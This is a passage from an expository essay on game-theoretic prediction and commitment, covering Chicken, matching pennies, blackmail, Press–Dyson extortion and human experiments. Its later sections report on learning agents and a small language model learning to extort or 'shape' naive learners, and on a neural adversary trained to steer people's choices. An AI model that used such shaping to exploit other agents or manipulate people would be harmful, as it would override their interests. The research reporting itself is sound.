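### Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

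| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. Suppose neither can foresee the other's move and each swerves half the time. Swerving and driving straight then have the same average payoff, 2.5, so neither driver has a reason to change, and they crash in a quarter of their games.

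Now suppose that B can foresee A's move and always makes his best response to it, and that A knows this. If she swerves, he will drive straight and she will get 2. If she drives straight, he will swerve and she will get 4. So she drives straight, and B gets only 2 despite his foresight. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), he counted six games in which the omniscient player's opponent gets her best outcome this way, out of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank all four outcomes. All six have two outcomes in which each player is making a best response to the other, and B's foresight lets A pick the one she prefers.

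B doesn't have to be infallible. If he is right with probability *p* whatever A does, her average payoffs are

straight: 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

swerve: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

Driving straight is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. At 90% accuracy, it pays her 3.7 and swerving pays 2.1.

Brams noted that the paradox also requires A to know about B's ability. If B keeps it secret and A swerves half the time, he drives straight whenever she swerves and swerves whenever she doesn't, averaging 3. Foresight therefore raises his payoff by half a point while he hides it, but lowers it by the same amount once she knows. Scriven feared that an enemy who noticed it was being predicted would start choosing at random, but in Chicken the danger is that the enemy will refuse to swerve.

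B is the mere mechanism here, in the strategic sense. A knows how B will respond to each of her moves and chooses the one that produces the response she wants. She can do this because B is well informed and acts rationally on what he knows.

### Predictability as commitment

If B could not foresee A's move, A would do equally well if she could move first and let B see what she had done. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) describes a driver who does this by ripping off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. Announcing that she will drive straight might not work, because B knows that she would rather swerve than crash. If B can foresee her move, she benefits from being predictable, because it commits her without her having to remove the wheel.

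The case is more complicated if B acts on a forecast instead of what he sees, because his move is then settled before A makes hers, like the contents of Newcomb's box. If she thinks he has foreseen that she will swerve, she will expect him to drive straight, so her best response is to swerve, as he foresaw. To be sure of getting 4, she has to treat her own choice as evidence of his, as a one-boxer would. Brams and Kilgour assume that the predicted player reasons this way. A driver who considered only the effects of her choice could get either 4 or 2.

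B can escape the paradox if he can commit to ignoring his forecast. If he simply doesn't look at it, the drivers are back in the original game, where they average 2.5. If A knows that he will drive straight whatever he foresees, she will swerve and he will get 4. He could also commit to copying whatever he foresees A doing. She then gets 3 for swerving and 1 for driving straight, so she swerves, and both get 3. He needs a commitment for this because copying her is never his best response. Either plan works only if A learns of it before she has committed herself. If she has already ripped off her wheel and B is bound to drive straight, each of them gets 1.

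In some other games, foresight helps both players. Brams and Kilgour identify eight such games and use one to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles from Cuba or keep them there, and the United States could stop at a blockade or bomb the missile sites. Several analysts have treated the crisis as Chicken. If they were right, and the Soviets knew the United States could foresee their move, the United States should have lost. The Soviets would have kept the missiles, and the Americans would have stopped at a blockade to avoid nuclear war.

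Brams and Kilgour think the Americans ranked the outcomes differently, preferring an air strike if the missiles stayed and a blockade if they went.

| | US blockades | US bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Soviets withdraw | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Soviets keep missiles | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

Against an American government that foresees their move, the Soviets get 3 for withdrawing and 1 for keeping the missiles, so they withdraw. Both sides then get 3, compared with an average of 2.5 if neither can foresee the other and both randomise as well as they can. The history is less secure than the arithmetic, because the American ranking of outcomes rests on a few remarks by the Kennedy brothers, and Brams and Kilgour say only that the president was predicting, "or at least hoping", that the blockade would be enough. But the Soviet payoffs are the same in both versions of the game, so a different American ranking is enough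 to turn American foresight from a handicap into an advantage.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. The matcher wins a penny from the other player if the choices are the same and loses a penny if they differ. A matcher who foresees every choice wins a penny every round, and one who is right with probability *p* wins an average of 2*p* − 1 pennies per round. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the predictable player gets no benefit from being predictable.

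The remedy is to toss a coin. Suppose it lands heads with probability *h*, and the matcher knows *h* but not how the coin will land. The matcher's best plan is to bet on the more likely side, which wins an average of 2*h* − 1 pennies per round if *h* is above 1/2. On average, a player whose coin lands heads 60% of the time loses a fifth of a penny per round, while a player with a fair coin loses nothing, however clever the matcher is.

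Randomising with a coin fails if the predictor can calculate how the coin will land, as Nozick's Martians could, and they would win every round. A player who used the digits of pi instead would be safe only from opponents who didn't know the method or couldn't compute the digits. Choosing each side half the time isn't enough either, because someone who alternates heads and tails does that and is perfectly predictable.

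People tend to randomise badly in their heads. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes an American radio programme that tested its listeners for telepathy in 1937. A panel in the studio concentrated on a random series, such as five heads or tails, and listeners wrote in with their guesses. The majority was right surprisingly often. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist on the programme, found that he could predict the guesses because listeners favoured the same few patterns every week. They guessed heads, heads, tails, heads, tails almost thirty times as often as five tails. When Goodfellow asked people to invent a series of five tosses, 78% started with heads. A matcher who bet on heads for that first toss would win an average of 0.56 pennies.

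Competition seems to help people choose more randomly. According to *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), earlier research found that people's choices show fewer identifiable biases when they play games like matching pennies, which reward randomness.

### The machines at Bell Labs

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine from electrical relays to play matching pennies against their colleagues at Bell Labs. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, reconstructed both in software from the original papers. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had changed its choice between them. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether the machine would have won more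 often by repeating its choice or by changing it.

If the machine had won on both of its last two visits to a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won once, it followed the counter three times out of four on average. If it had lost both times, it chose at random, so an opponent who had begun to outguess it could no longer predict its moves.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). If its opponents had tossed fair coins, the chance of a score that high would have been less than one in a billion. The machine had therefore found some real habits in their play, but it won only about six and a half more pennies than it lost per hundred rounds, so most of their play was still unpredictable to it.

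Shannon's simpler machine tracked the human player's habits in the same eight kinds of situation. It chose at random until it found a pattern that the player had repeated, according to the memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). A South China Morning Post review of Poundstone's book reports that the machine "beat all comers" with 16 bits of memory, but gives no scores. Hagelbarger wrote that Shannon's machine beat his own by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games, and Breazu and colleagues got an average of 55.8 to 44.2 in simulated matches of 100 rounds.

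Shannon's machine followed a fixed rule, so a person who knew the rule could have predicted many of its guesses and beaten it easily. Once she has made the same move twice in a given situation, the machine predicts that she will make it again, so she does the opposite and wins. The machine's memory for that situation now holds one move of each kind, so it guesses at random next time. She repeats her new move, winning half the time, and the memory again holds two identical moves. Doing this in all eight situations, she would win about 75% of the rounds.

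Tian and colleagues' own program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. It estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning and how this changes after a win or a loss. At level 0, a player assumes the opponent will repeat the last move. At level 1, a player assumes the opponent is at level 0, and so on. Reasoning more steps ahead isn't always better. In this model, a matcher at level 3 repeats her own last choice, so an opponent at level 0, who expects that, beats her every time.

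### Threats

Being foreseen costs a player money in matching pennies, but it can protect the target of a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which develops a theory on which an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its decision procedure. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

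Once the letter arrives, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying. People who follow either theory therefore get the letter. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because the blackmailer's forecast depends on the same procedure as the target's decision. The blackmailer foresees the refusal and has no reason to make the threat, so the target loses nothing.

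The argument holds only if the predictor is very accurate. Suppose the blackmailer identifies both refusers and payers correctly with probability *p* and always acts on her forecast. A refuser then loses $1,000,000(1 − *p*) on average, and a payer loses $1,000*p*. Refusing is cheaper only if *p* is above about 0.999. At 99%, refusing costs $10,000 on average, while paying costs $990. A cautious blackmailer with $1,000,000 of her own at stake would not threaten anyone on such an unreliable forecast, but one with less to lose might.

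The usual objection is that the blackmailer can also make a commitment. Like B in Chicken, she could ignore her forecast and threaten everyone, and if her targets know that she will do this, each of them does better to pay. Whether this is worth her while depends on how many refuse anyway. If a share *r* of them do, she gains an average of

1,000(1 − *r*) − 1,000,000*r*

dollars per target, which is positive only if fewer than one target in 1,001 refuses. But if carrying out the threat cost her only $100, she would come out ahead as long as fewer than about 91% refused. If it cost her nothing, foreseeing a refusal would give her no reason to hold back.

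A defender of refusal can reply that the blackmailer committed herself only because she expected people to give in, and that she wouldn't have done so had she foreseen that they would refuse even committed blackmailers. This reply works against a blackmailer who studies her targets before deciding whether to commit, but not against one who committed without looking. She can reply that her targets resolved to refuse only because they expected her to back down. As Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), each side wants the other to have to adapt to its commitment, so each is tempted to commit early, before it has thought things through. If both do so, the outcome can be terrible for both. Yudkowsky and Soares's example avoids this problem by stipulating that the blackmailer is the one who adapts.

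### Agent simulates predictor

Foresight can also be a handicap in a version of Newcomb's problem posed by the computer scientist Gary Drescher and known as "agent simulates predictor". The chooser has far more computing power than the predictor, so she can simulate it in full and work out its forecast before she chooses. The predictor can't simulate her, but it knows in general terms how she makes decisions and how much computing power she has.

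Once she has calculated the predictor's forecast, she treats the contents of the closed box as fixed and takes both boxes whether it is full or empty. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her, because it knows she will calculate its forecast and then take whatever pays best. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and she gets $1,000. A chooser who couldn't simulate the predictor and took only the closed box for the usual reasons would have received $1,000,000.

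The problem was meant to challenge theories that favor taking one box. They favor it because the forecast depends on the chooser's procedure, but a chooser who has already computed the forecast no longer treats it as depending on her decision. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates the problem for two players. A expects B to foresee her move and give way, so A takes the aggressive option, and B does give way. One reader of the post pointed out that this game is really Chicken. The powerful chooser is in B's position, because the other side settled its move knowing that she would make her best response to it.

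The proposed solutions resemble B's escape from the paradox of omniscience. Before she calculates the forecast, the chooser could commit to a policy, such as taking one box whatever the calculation shows. The predictor fills the box if it can work out that she will keep to this policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposed that an agent should think briefly, use what it has learned to choose a policy for responding to its later conclusions, and only then go on thinking.

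It is hard to decide how short that time should be. An agent that fixes its policy too early may choose badly because it knows so little, but if it waits too long, it may already have computed the forecast.

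## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain from following a fixed rule even if the other player never discovers it, as long as the other player keeps adjusting his play to raise his own payoff. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver gains from committing herself only if the other driver learns of it in time.

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in the table are in euros, and hers come first.

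| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0.50 |
| She defects | 0.50, 0 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Each player earns more in a given round by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once and care only about their own payoffs, both defect and get 0.10, though they could have had 0.30 each by cooperating. Over many rounds, a player who defects may earn less later as a result. The best-known rule for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the 1980s.

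### How one player can fix the shares

Let *P* be the payoff for mutual defection, here 0.10. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force

(her average payoff − *P*) = χ × (his average payoff − *P*)

in the long run, whatever he does. She can choose any χ from 1 upwards. If χ is 3, she gains three cents above *P* for every cent he gains. Press and Dyson called such a strategy extortionate if χ is above 1. Tit for tat has a χ of 1, so it forces equal payoffs.

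The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) used a rule with an extortion factor (χ) of 3 that always defects in the first round.

| Last round | Chance that she cooperates next | Her gain above *P*, minus three times his |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.692 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 |
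| She cooperated, he defected | 0 | −0.10 − 1.20 = −1.30 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 0.538 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how far the round favoured her, compared with the 3-to-1 split she wants. Her probability of cooperating next is her last move, counted as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, plus the last column divided by 1.30. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 1 − 0.40/1.30, or 0.692. So she becomes more cooperative after a round that gave her more than her share, and less cooperative after one that gave her less.

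Let *c*(*t*) be the probability that she cooperates in round *t*, and let *g*(*t*) and *h*(*t*) be the amounts above *P* that she and he can expect in that round. Then

*c*(*t* + 1) − *c*(*t*) = (*g*(*t*) − 3*h*(*t*))/1.30

If one adds up these equations for *T* rounds, all the probabilities on the left cancel except the last and the first. With *G* and *H* for the two players' total expected gains, this leaves

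*c*(*T* + 1) − *c*(1) = (*G* − 3*H*)/1.30

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so her total gain stays within €1.30 of three times his, however long they play. That is at most about two cents a round over 60 rounds, and almost nothing per round over thousands. The argument holds whatever strategy he uses, so he can't get round the rule by remembering more than she does or by timing his moves.

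This version of the proof follows Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*. Press and Dyson's own proof writes the long-run payoffs in terms of determinants, numbers calculated from square tables, in which one column depends only on her rule. If she makes that column proportional to the column of payoffs, the determinant is zero, so they called these rules zero-determinant strategies. For payoffs in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1 : 0, as here, her four probabilities are

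1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0

where φ sets how strongly she reacts and can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). The rule in the table has χ = 3 and φ = 1/13.

The same method lets her fix his payoff. Suppose she cooperates two times in three if he has just cooperated, never if she cooperated and he defected, and one time in three if both defected. He will then average 0.20 whatever he does. She can't fix her own payoff this way. Press and Dyson pointed out that by switching slowly between such rules, she could make his payoff depend on any feature of his last thousand moves, and so train him to behave as she liked.

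Her power shrinks if the game may soon end. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) identified exactly which relations between payoffs a player can enforce when there is only some probability of another round after each one. To enforce a 3-to-1 split with these payoffs, she needs that probability to be at least 9/13, or about 69%. They also proved that she never needs to look back more than one round.

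### Adapting or refusing

Suppose he always cooperates against the 3-to-1 rule. If she cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, then

*x* = 0.692*x* + 0.538(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 0.636. He earns 0.30 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.19. She earns 0.30 in those rounds and 0.50 in the rest, for an average of 0.37. Her gain above 0.10 is three times his, as it is for every other way he could play.

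| What he does | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tosses a fair coin each round | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Always cooperates | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Press and Dyson called a player "evolutionary" if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering hers. Such a player tends to move down the table because each step earns him more. They simulated ten players of this kind against a rule with a χ of 5, and all ten ended up cooperating fully, with payoffs equivalent to 0.16 for them and 0.39 for her. They hadn't proved that this must always happen, but their simulations made it seem likely. As χ increases, his reward for cooperating shrinks towards nothing, and her payoff never exceeds about 0.43.

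To do this, she only has to predict that he will keep doing whatever gives him a higher payoff, not what his individual moves will be. Her control is incomplete, because the rule fixes only the ratio of their gains, and he decides how large they are.

He can use this if he realises that she might change her rule. Press and Dyson described such a player as having a theory of mind. For him, the game is like the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, hoping that she will settle for less. But if she has set her rule and left, refusing achieves nothing. According to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, Dyson said the winning strategy was to "go to lunch".

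The extortioner is therefore the more machine-like of the two. She follows a fixed rule, while he learns from the results of his choices and makes better ones. Like the driver who rips off her steering wheel, she does well because he can no longer influence what she will do.

### Winning matches and scoring points

In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) found the theorem astounding but thought it did not support the claims some commentators had drawn from it. They had concluded that selfishness beats cooperation after all, and one, whom Shulman quotes, wrote that the best strategy "removes agency from its opponent".

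Tit for tat owes its reputation to its total score against many different players. It never outscores its opponent in a match, but it does well overall because many of its matches are cooperative, which gives both sides high scores. An extortioner never does worse than its opponent in the long run, but its own score may be very low. Against tit for tat, it ends up in mutual defection. Two extortioners also get only *P* each, since neither can gain three times as much as the other unless both gain nothing.

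Shulman cites a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about twenty strategies. One that forced a 2-to-1 split won more matches than any other except the strategy of always defecting, but it came second to last on points, ahead of only that strategy. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

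Extortioners face the same problem in an evolving population, because they meet each other more often as they become more common. They could do better by recognising each other and cooperating, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because their opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

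Shulman's criticism seems right, but it doesn't affect the theorem in the case that matters here, where one player steers a single opponent who adapts. The remark about agency is wrong even in that case, because the extortioner relies on her opponent to act as an agent who notices what raises his score and chooses it.

### People against extortioners

Hilbe and his colleagues tested this on 60 biology students in Germany, who each played 60 rounds for real money. Each student faced a computer program, but the instructions didn't say whether the opponent was a person or a machine. Sixteen students faced the 3-to-1 rule, and 14 faced a milder version with a χ of 1.5. The other 30 faced one of two generous rules, which tie the payoffs to the reward for mutual cooperation rather than *P*. If the student's average fell one cent below 0.30, the program's fell three cents below it under the stronger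 generous rule and one and a half cents below it under the milder one.

Students could gain about the same amount of money by cooperating against either rule. Against the 3-to-1 rule, a student would average 0.19 by always cooperating and 0.10 by always defecting. Against the stronger generous rule, the averages would be 0.30 and 0.22. If students cared only about their own earnings and learned equally fast, they should have cooperated at least as much with the extortioner as with the generous player.

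The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs it rose only from 30% to 40%, which may have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

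The extortioners still earned more than the students they played, as the theorem implies. But the strong extortioner averaged only 0.192 a round and the mild one 0.208, compared with 0.235 and 0.237 for the generous programs. Judging by their total earnings, the students who faced the strong extortioner averaged about 0.13 a round, much less than the 0.19 they could have earned. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. They interpreted this as a form of costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

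Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected the result depended on two features of the experiment. Sixty rounds might be too few to learn how a partly random opponent works, and people might resent extortion less when it came from a machine. They had 256 students play the same strong extortioner or the same strong generous program. Half the students knew they were playing a computer, and half played 500 rounds instead of 60.

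The extortioner outscored the generous program only when students both knew their opponent was a computer and played 500 rounds. In this group, the extortioner averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26, on a scale where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection 1. Students cooperated about equally often with the two programs, 68% of the time with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than constant mutual cooperation would have given it. The 3-to-1 relation implies that its opponents averaged only about 1.65 over the whole game. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a computer kept resisting the extortioner.

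### Whether a mechanism would refuse

An extortioner who expected people to maximise their earnings would have been wrong about most of the students in the 2014 experiment. But turning down money doesn't by itself show that the students were more than mechanisms, because tit for tat, one of the simplest mechanisms in the game, also forgoes money against an extortioner.

It may also be just what an agent with different goals would do. Suppose that every cent by which she is ahead bothers him as much as losing α cents of his own. Each cent he gains puts her a further χ − 1 cents ahead, so it is worth only

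1 − α(χ − 1)

to him. With a χ of 3, this is negative if α is above 1/2, and he then does best to defect in every round. He is still maximising something, but the extortioner has left part of it out. If she knew his α, she could bring him round by choosing any χ below 1 + 1/α. For someone with an α of 0.6, a χ of 2.6 would work and a χ of 2.7 would not. Better information about his goals would give her back her control, although on terms less favourable to her.

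An extortioner has more trouble with a player who refuses in order to make her change her rule. He may be willing to accept a 3-to-1 split if he has to, but his refusals hide this. She can't work out the worst split he would accept from the ones he rejects, because he rejects offers partly to influence what she offers next.

The 2016 experiment shows that such reasons matter, but not which of them matters more. People who refuse because they resent unfairness may not mind scoring less than a computer, and people who refuse in order to bargain may see no point in bargaining with one. Knowing about the computer may also have encouraged students to experiment until they found what earned them more. In any case, people who faced the same rule and the same payoffs behaved differently because of what they believed about their opponent, whereas tit for tat would have played the same way in both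 groups.

The effect of refusal also depends on what the extortioner wants. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), people played each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, both players could compete for the bonus, and the rest had no bonus. Without a bonus, people cooperated 55% of the time, and some played much like the generous programs. With a bonus, cooperation fell to 35%, and some players' results resembled extortion.

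Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less than the generous players in the other pairs before the bonus, and more with it. Their partners had little hope of changing their minds. With payoffs like those in the table, a partner facing a strict 3-to-1 extortioner could deny her the bonus only by holding his own earnings to about half a cent a round more than mutual defection would pay. But Becks and Milinski identified extortion from the pattern of payoffs, so the players may just have been trying to stay ahead, without following anything like Press and Dyson's rule.

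People may find extortion easier when others can see what they are doing. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used a related game in which only one of the two players can extort, by cooperating part of the time. The other player does best by cooperating if the extortioner cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Partners changed every round. Some partners saw how often the potential extortioner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, and others saw only that player's last move.

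When partners could see the full rate of cooperation, 10 of 29 potential extortioners earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. When each submitted a strategy in advance for a computer to play, 17 of 29 did so. When partners saw only the last move, none succeeded under either procedure. Being predictable helps the player making the demand, as it does in Chicken. An extortioner who cooperates three-quarters of the time needs partners to know it, because a partner who sees only one defection can't tell such a player from someone who always defects.

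### Programs that learn to extort

Press and Dyson derived their extortion strategies mathematically, but computer programs can also discover extortion by trial and error. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), paired two kinds of learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

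A naive learner changes its strategy after each batch of games to earn more, and treats the other player as fixed. A learning-aware program sees a whole series of games, including how the naive learner's play changes, and its training rewards its total score over the series. It can therefore learn to accept lower scores in early games to make the naive learner easier to exploit later, which researchers call shaping. Even learning-aware programs that started from pure defection learned to extort naive learners.

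Meulemans and his colleagues then had two learning-aware programs play each other after both had learned extortion, and both became cooperative. Learning-aware programs also came to cooperate with each other in groups that included naive learners, but in groups without naive learners they all defected. The naive learners matter because a program that starts by defecting learns by playing them that its own moves can make another player more cooperative.

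The shaping programs had a built-in advantage, since they saw many games at a time and changed more slowly than the programs they shaped. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this difference by using neural networks that read the history of the current game before each move. Through in-context learning, such a network can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its internal settings, or weights. Training then changes the weights between games, so each network learns quickly within a game and slowly across games.

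Each network played half of its 100-round games against another learning network and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The network was not told which kind of opponent it had. Weis and her colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of trial and error. In the other, the network also learned to predict how games would continue, then favoured moves that led to better results in its own simulations. With both methods, the networks learned to cooperate with each other.

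The networks ended in mutual defection if Weis and her colleagues trained them only against other learning networks, or gave each network its opponent's identity at the start of each game. A network with this information has less need to learn from its opponent's moves, so the opponent has less chance to influence it.

To find out where the cooperation came from, they repeated the process in steps.

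1. They trained a network only against the simple opponents. It learned to work out during a game what kind of opponent it faced and to settle on the best response.
2. They froze this network's weights and trained a new network against it alone. The new network learned extortion. It drew the frozen one into cooperating more than it did itself, and so took the larger share.
3. They paired two networks that had learned extortion in this way and let both continue training. Within each game, each drew the other towards cooperating more, and training then reinforced the change until both were cooperative.

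In the second step, the extortioner trained by prediction earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would have got from constant mutual cooperation. The one trained by trial and error earned about 1.25, apparently by a more irregular kind of exploitation. The third step was also less reliable with trial and error, because pairs first moved towards cooperation but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random starting conditions. The claim that mutual extortion leads to cooperation is better supported for training by prediction than for training by trial and error.

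This result is consistent with the earlier point that two extortioners get only *P* each, because Press and Dyson's extortioners never change their strategies. An extortionate rule rewards the other player for cooperating more. A fixed extortioner ignores this reward when another player offers it, but a learning one responds to it. As two learning extortioners each cooperate more to earn more from the other, they stop following extortionate rules.

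### Shaping language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried shaping with a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Two copies of the model played 20-round games, giving each move as a single letter. One, a naive learner, updated after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games and saw a running count of all the outcomes so far.

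Two naive learners always ended in mutual defection, scoring 1 each. Against a shaper, the naive learner averaged 0.10 and the shaper 3.96. The shaper's score was close to the maximum possible in this game and higher than any strategy of Press and Dyson's kind could have achieved. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it again slowly until it was defecting almost all the time.

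This is worse for the learner than anything in Press and Dyson's theorem, where the victim is making his best response and never falls below *P* in the long run. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 by following the simple rule of always defecting, but its training led it to a strategy that earned less. The same happened in matching pennies, where the shaper won almost every round, although the learner could have broken even on average by tossing a coin. In Chicken, the shaper almost always drove straight while the learner swerved.

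Garcia Segura and her colleagues also used shaping to help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a hare gets a smaller reward whatever the other does. Pairs of naive learners usually settled for hares and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both hunted stags and averaged 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that paid the shaper most for mutual cooperation, the naive learner's average rose from 1 to 2.86. The researchers tested only one small model and did not let the players talk to each other, so larger models that can negotiate might behave differently.

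### One-sided and mutual steering

In all these cases of one-sided steering, one player adapts and the other adapts more slowly or not at all. Hilbe and his colleagues note that extortion succeeds in evolutionary models under much the same conditions. The steerer doesn't need to be more intelligent. Four numbers are enough to specify Press and Dyson's extortioner, and the two copies of gemma differed only in how often they updated and in what they could see. The other player can be steered because it learns from experience, an ability that usually counts in favour of calling it an agent.

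Whether one-sided steering harms the other player depends on the payoffs, as it did for the shopkeeper's customer. In the stag hunt, a shaper tripled the naive learner's payoff, while in matching pennies a shaper took nearly as much from the naive learner as the game allowed. Meulemans and his colleagues found a mixed case in a game where two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Their shaping program got the naive learner to do more of the cleaning, but the learner still earned more than it did with programs trained by other methods.

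Mutual steering gives each player some protection, because a player that tries to take too much from another learner is also subject to its influence. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation. The learning-aware programs also needed naive learners in their group, and the networks in the 2026 study needed varied opponents and uncertainty about whom they were facing. Meulemans and colleagues also examined an older method called LOLA, in which each program calculates how its opponent will learn over the next few steps and adjusts itself accordingly. Two such programs cooperated if they looked only a few steps ahead. If they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly, because each was in effect planning for a naive learner while playing another extortioner.

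When two extortioners end up cooperating, each is still trying to raise only its own score, and cooperates because the other's responses make that the best way to do it. If one stopped training while the other continued, it could end up in the same position as the frozen network that Weis and colleagues used in their second step, and its partner would again benefit from learning to extort it.

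## Machines trained to steer people's choices

In one step of their experiment, Weis and colleagues froze a network's weights and trained a second network to exploit it. The same method can work on people if the frozen network imitates them well enough. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed this with three simple tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

The researchers began with records of people doing each task in the ordinary way, using other researchers' published records for the first task. They trained a small neural network, the learner model, on these records to predict a person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then froze the learner model and trained a second program, the adversary, against it, because training the adversary on people directly would have taken far too long. The adversary controlled what the learner model saw or earned, and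 it scored points whenever the learner model did what the researchers wanted.

Finally, the adversary interacted with new people. In two of the tasks, the learner model tracked each person's choices, and its internal state gave the adversary a running estimate of what the person would do next. In the earlier notation, the learner model estimates *f*, a person's response to each possible input, and the adversary chooses *x*. The estimate of *f* can be very simple, as the learner models had between three and ten units, according to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

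### Two buttons and an attention test

In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It was trained to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each.

People never saw whether the square they didn't choose held a reward, and the adversary learned to exploit this. In simulations, it first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the player seemed to be choosing the target consistently, it placed rewards on the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for when the player switched away. One simulated player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target.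 The adversary placed a reward on the other square right after each such visit, as the player was returning to the target.

The 157 new people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model, so some of the adversary's success depended on features of the model that these people didn't share. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose choices trained the model may have differed from those who faced the adversary. The adversary may also push people into situations that the recorded players never met, where the model has to extrapolate. Bellot and colleagues' watcher had the same problem with the two treatments.

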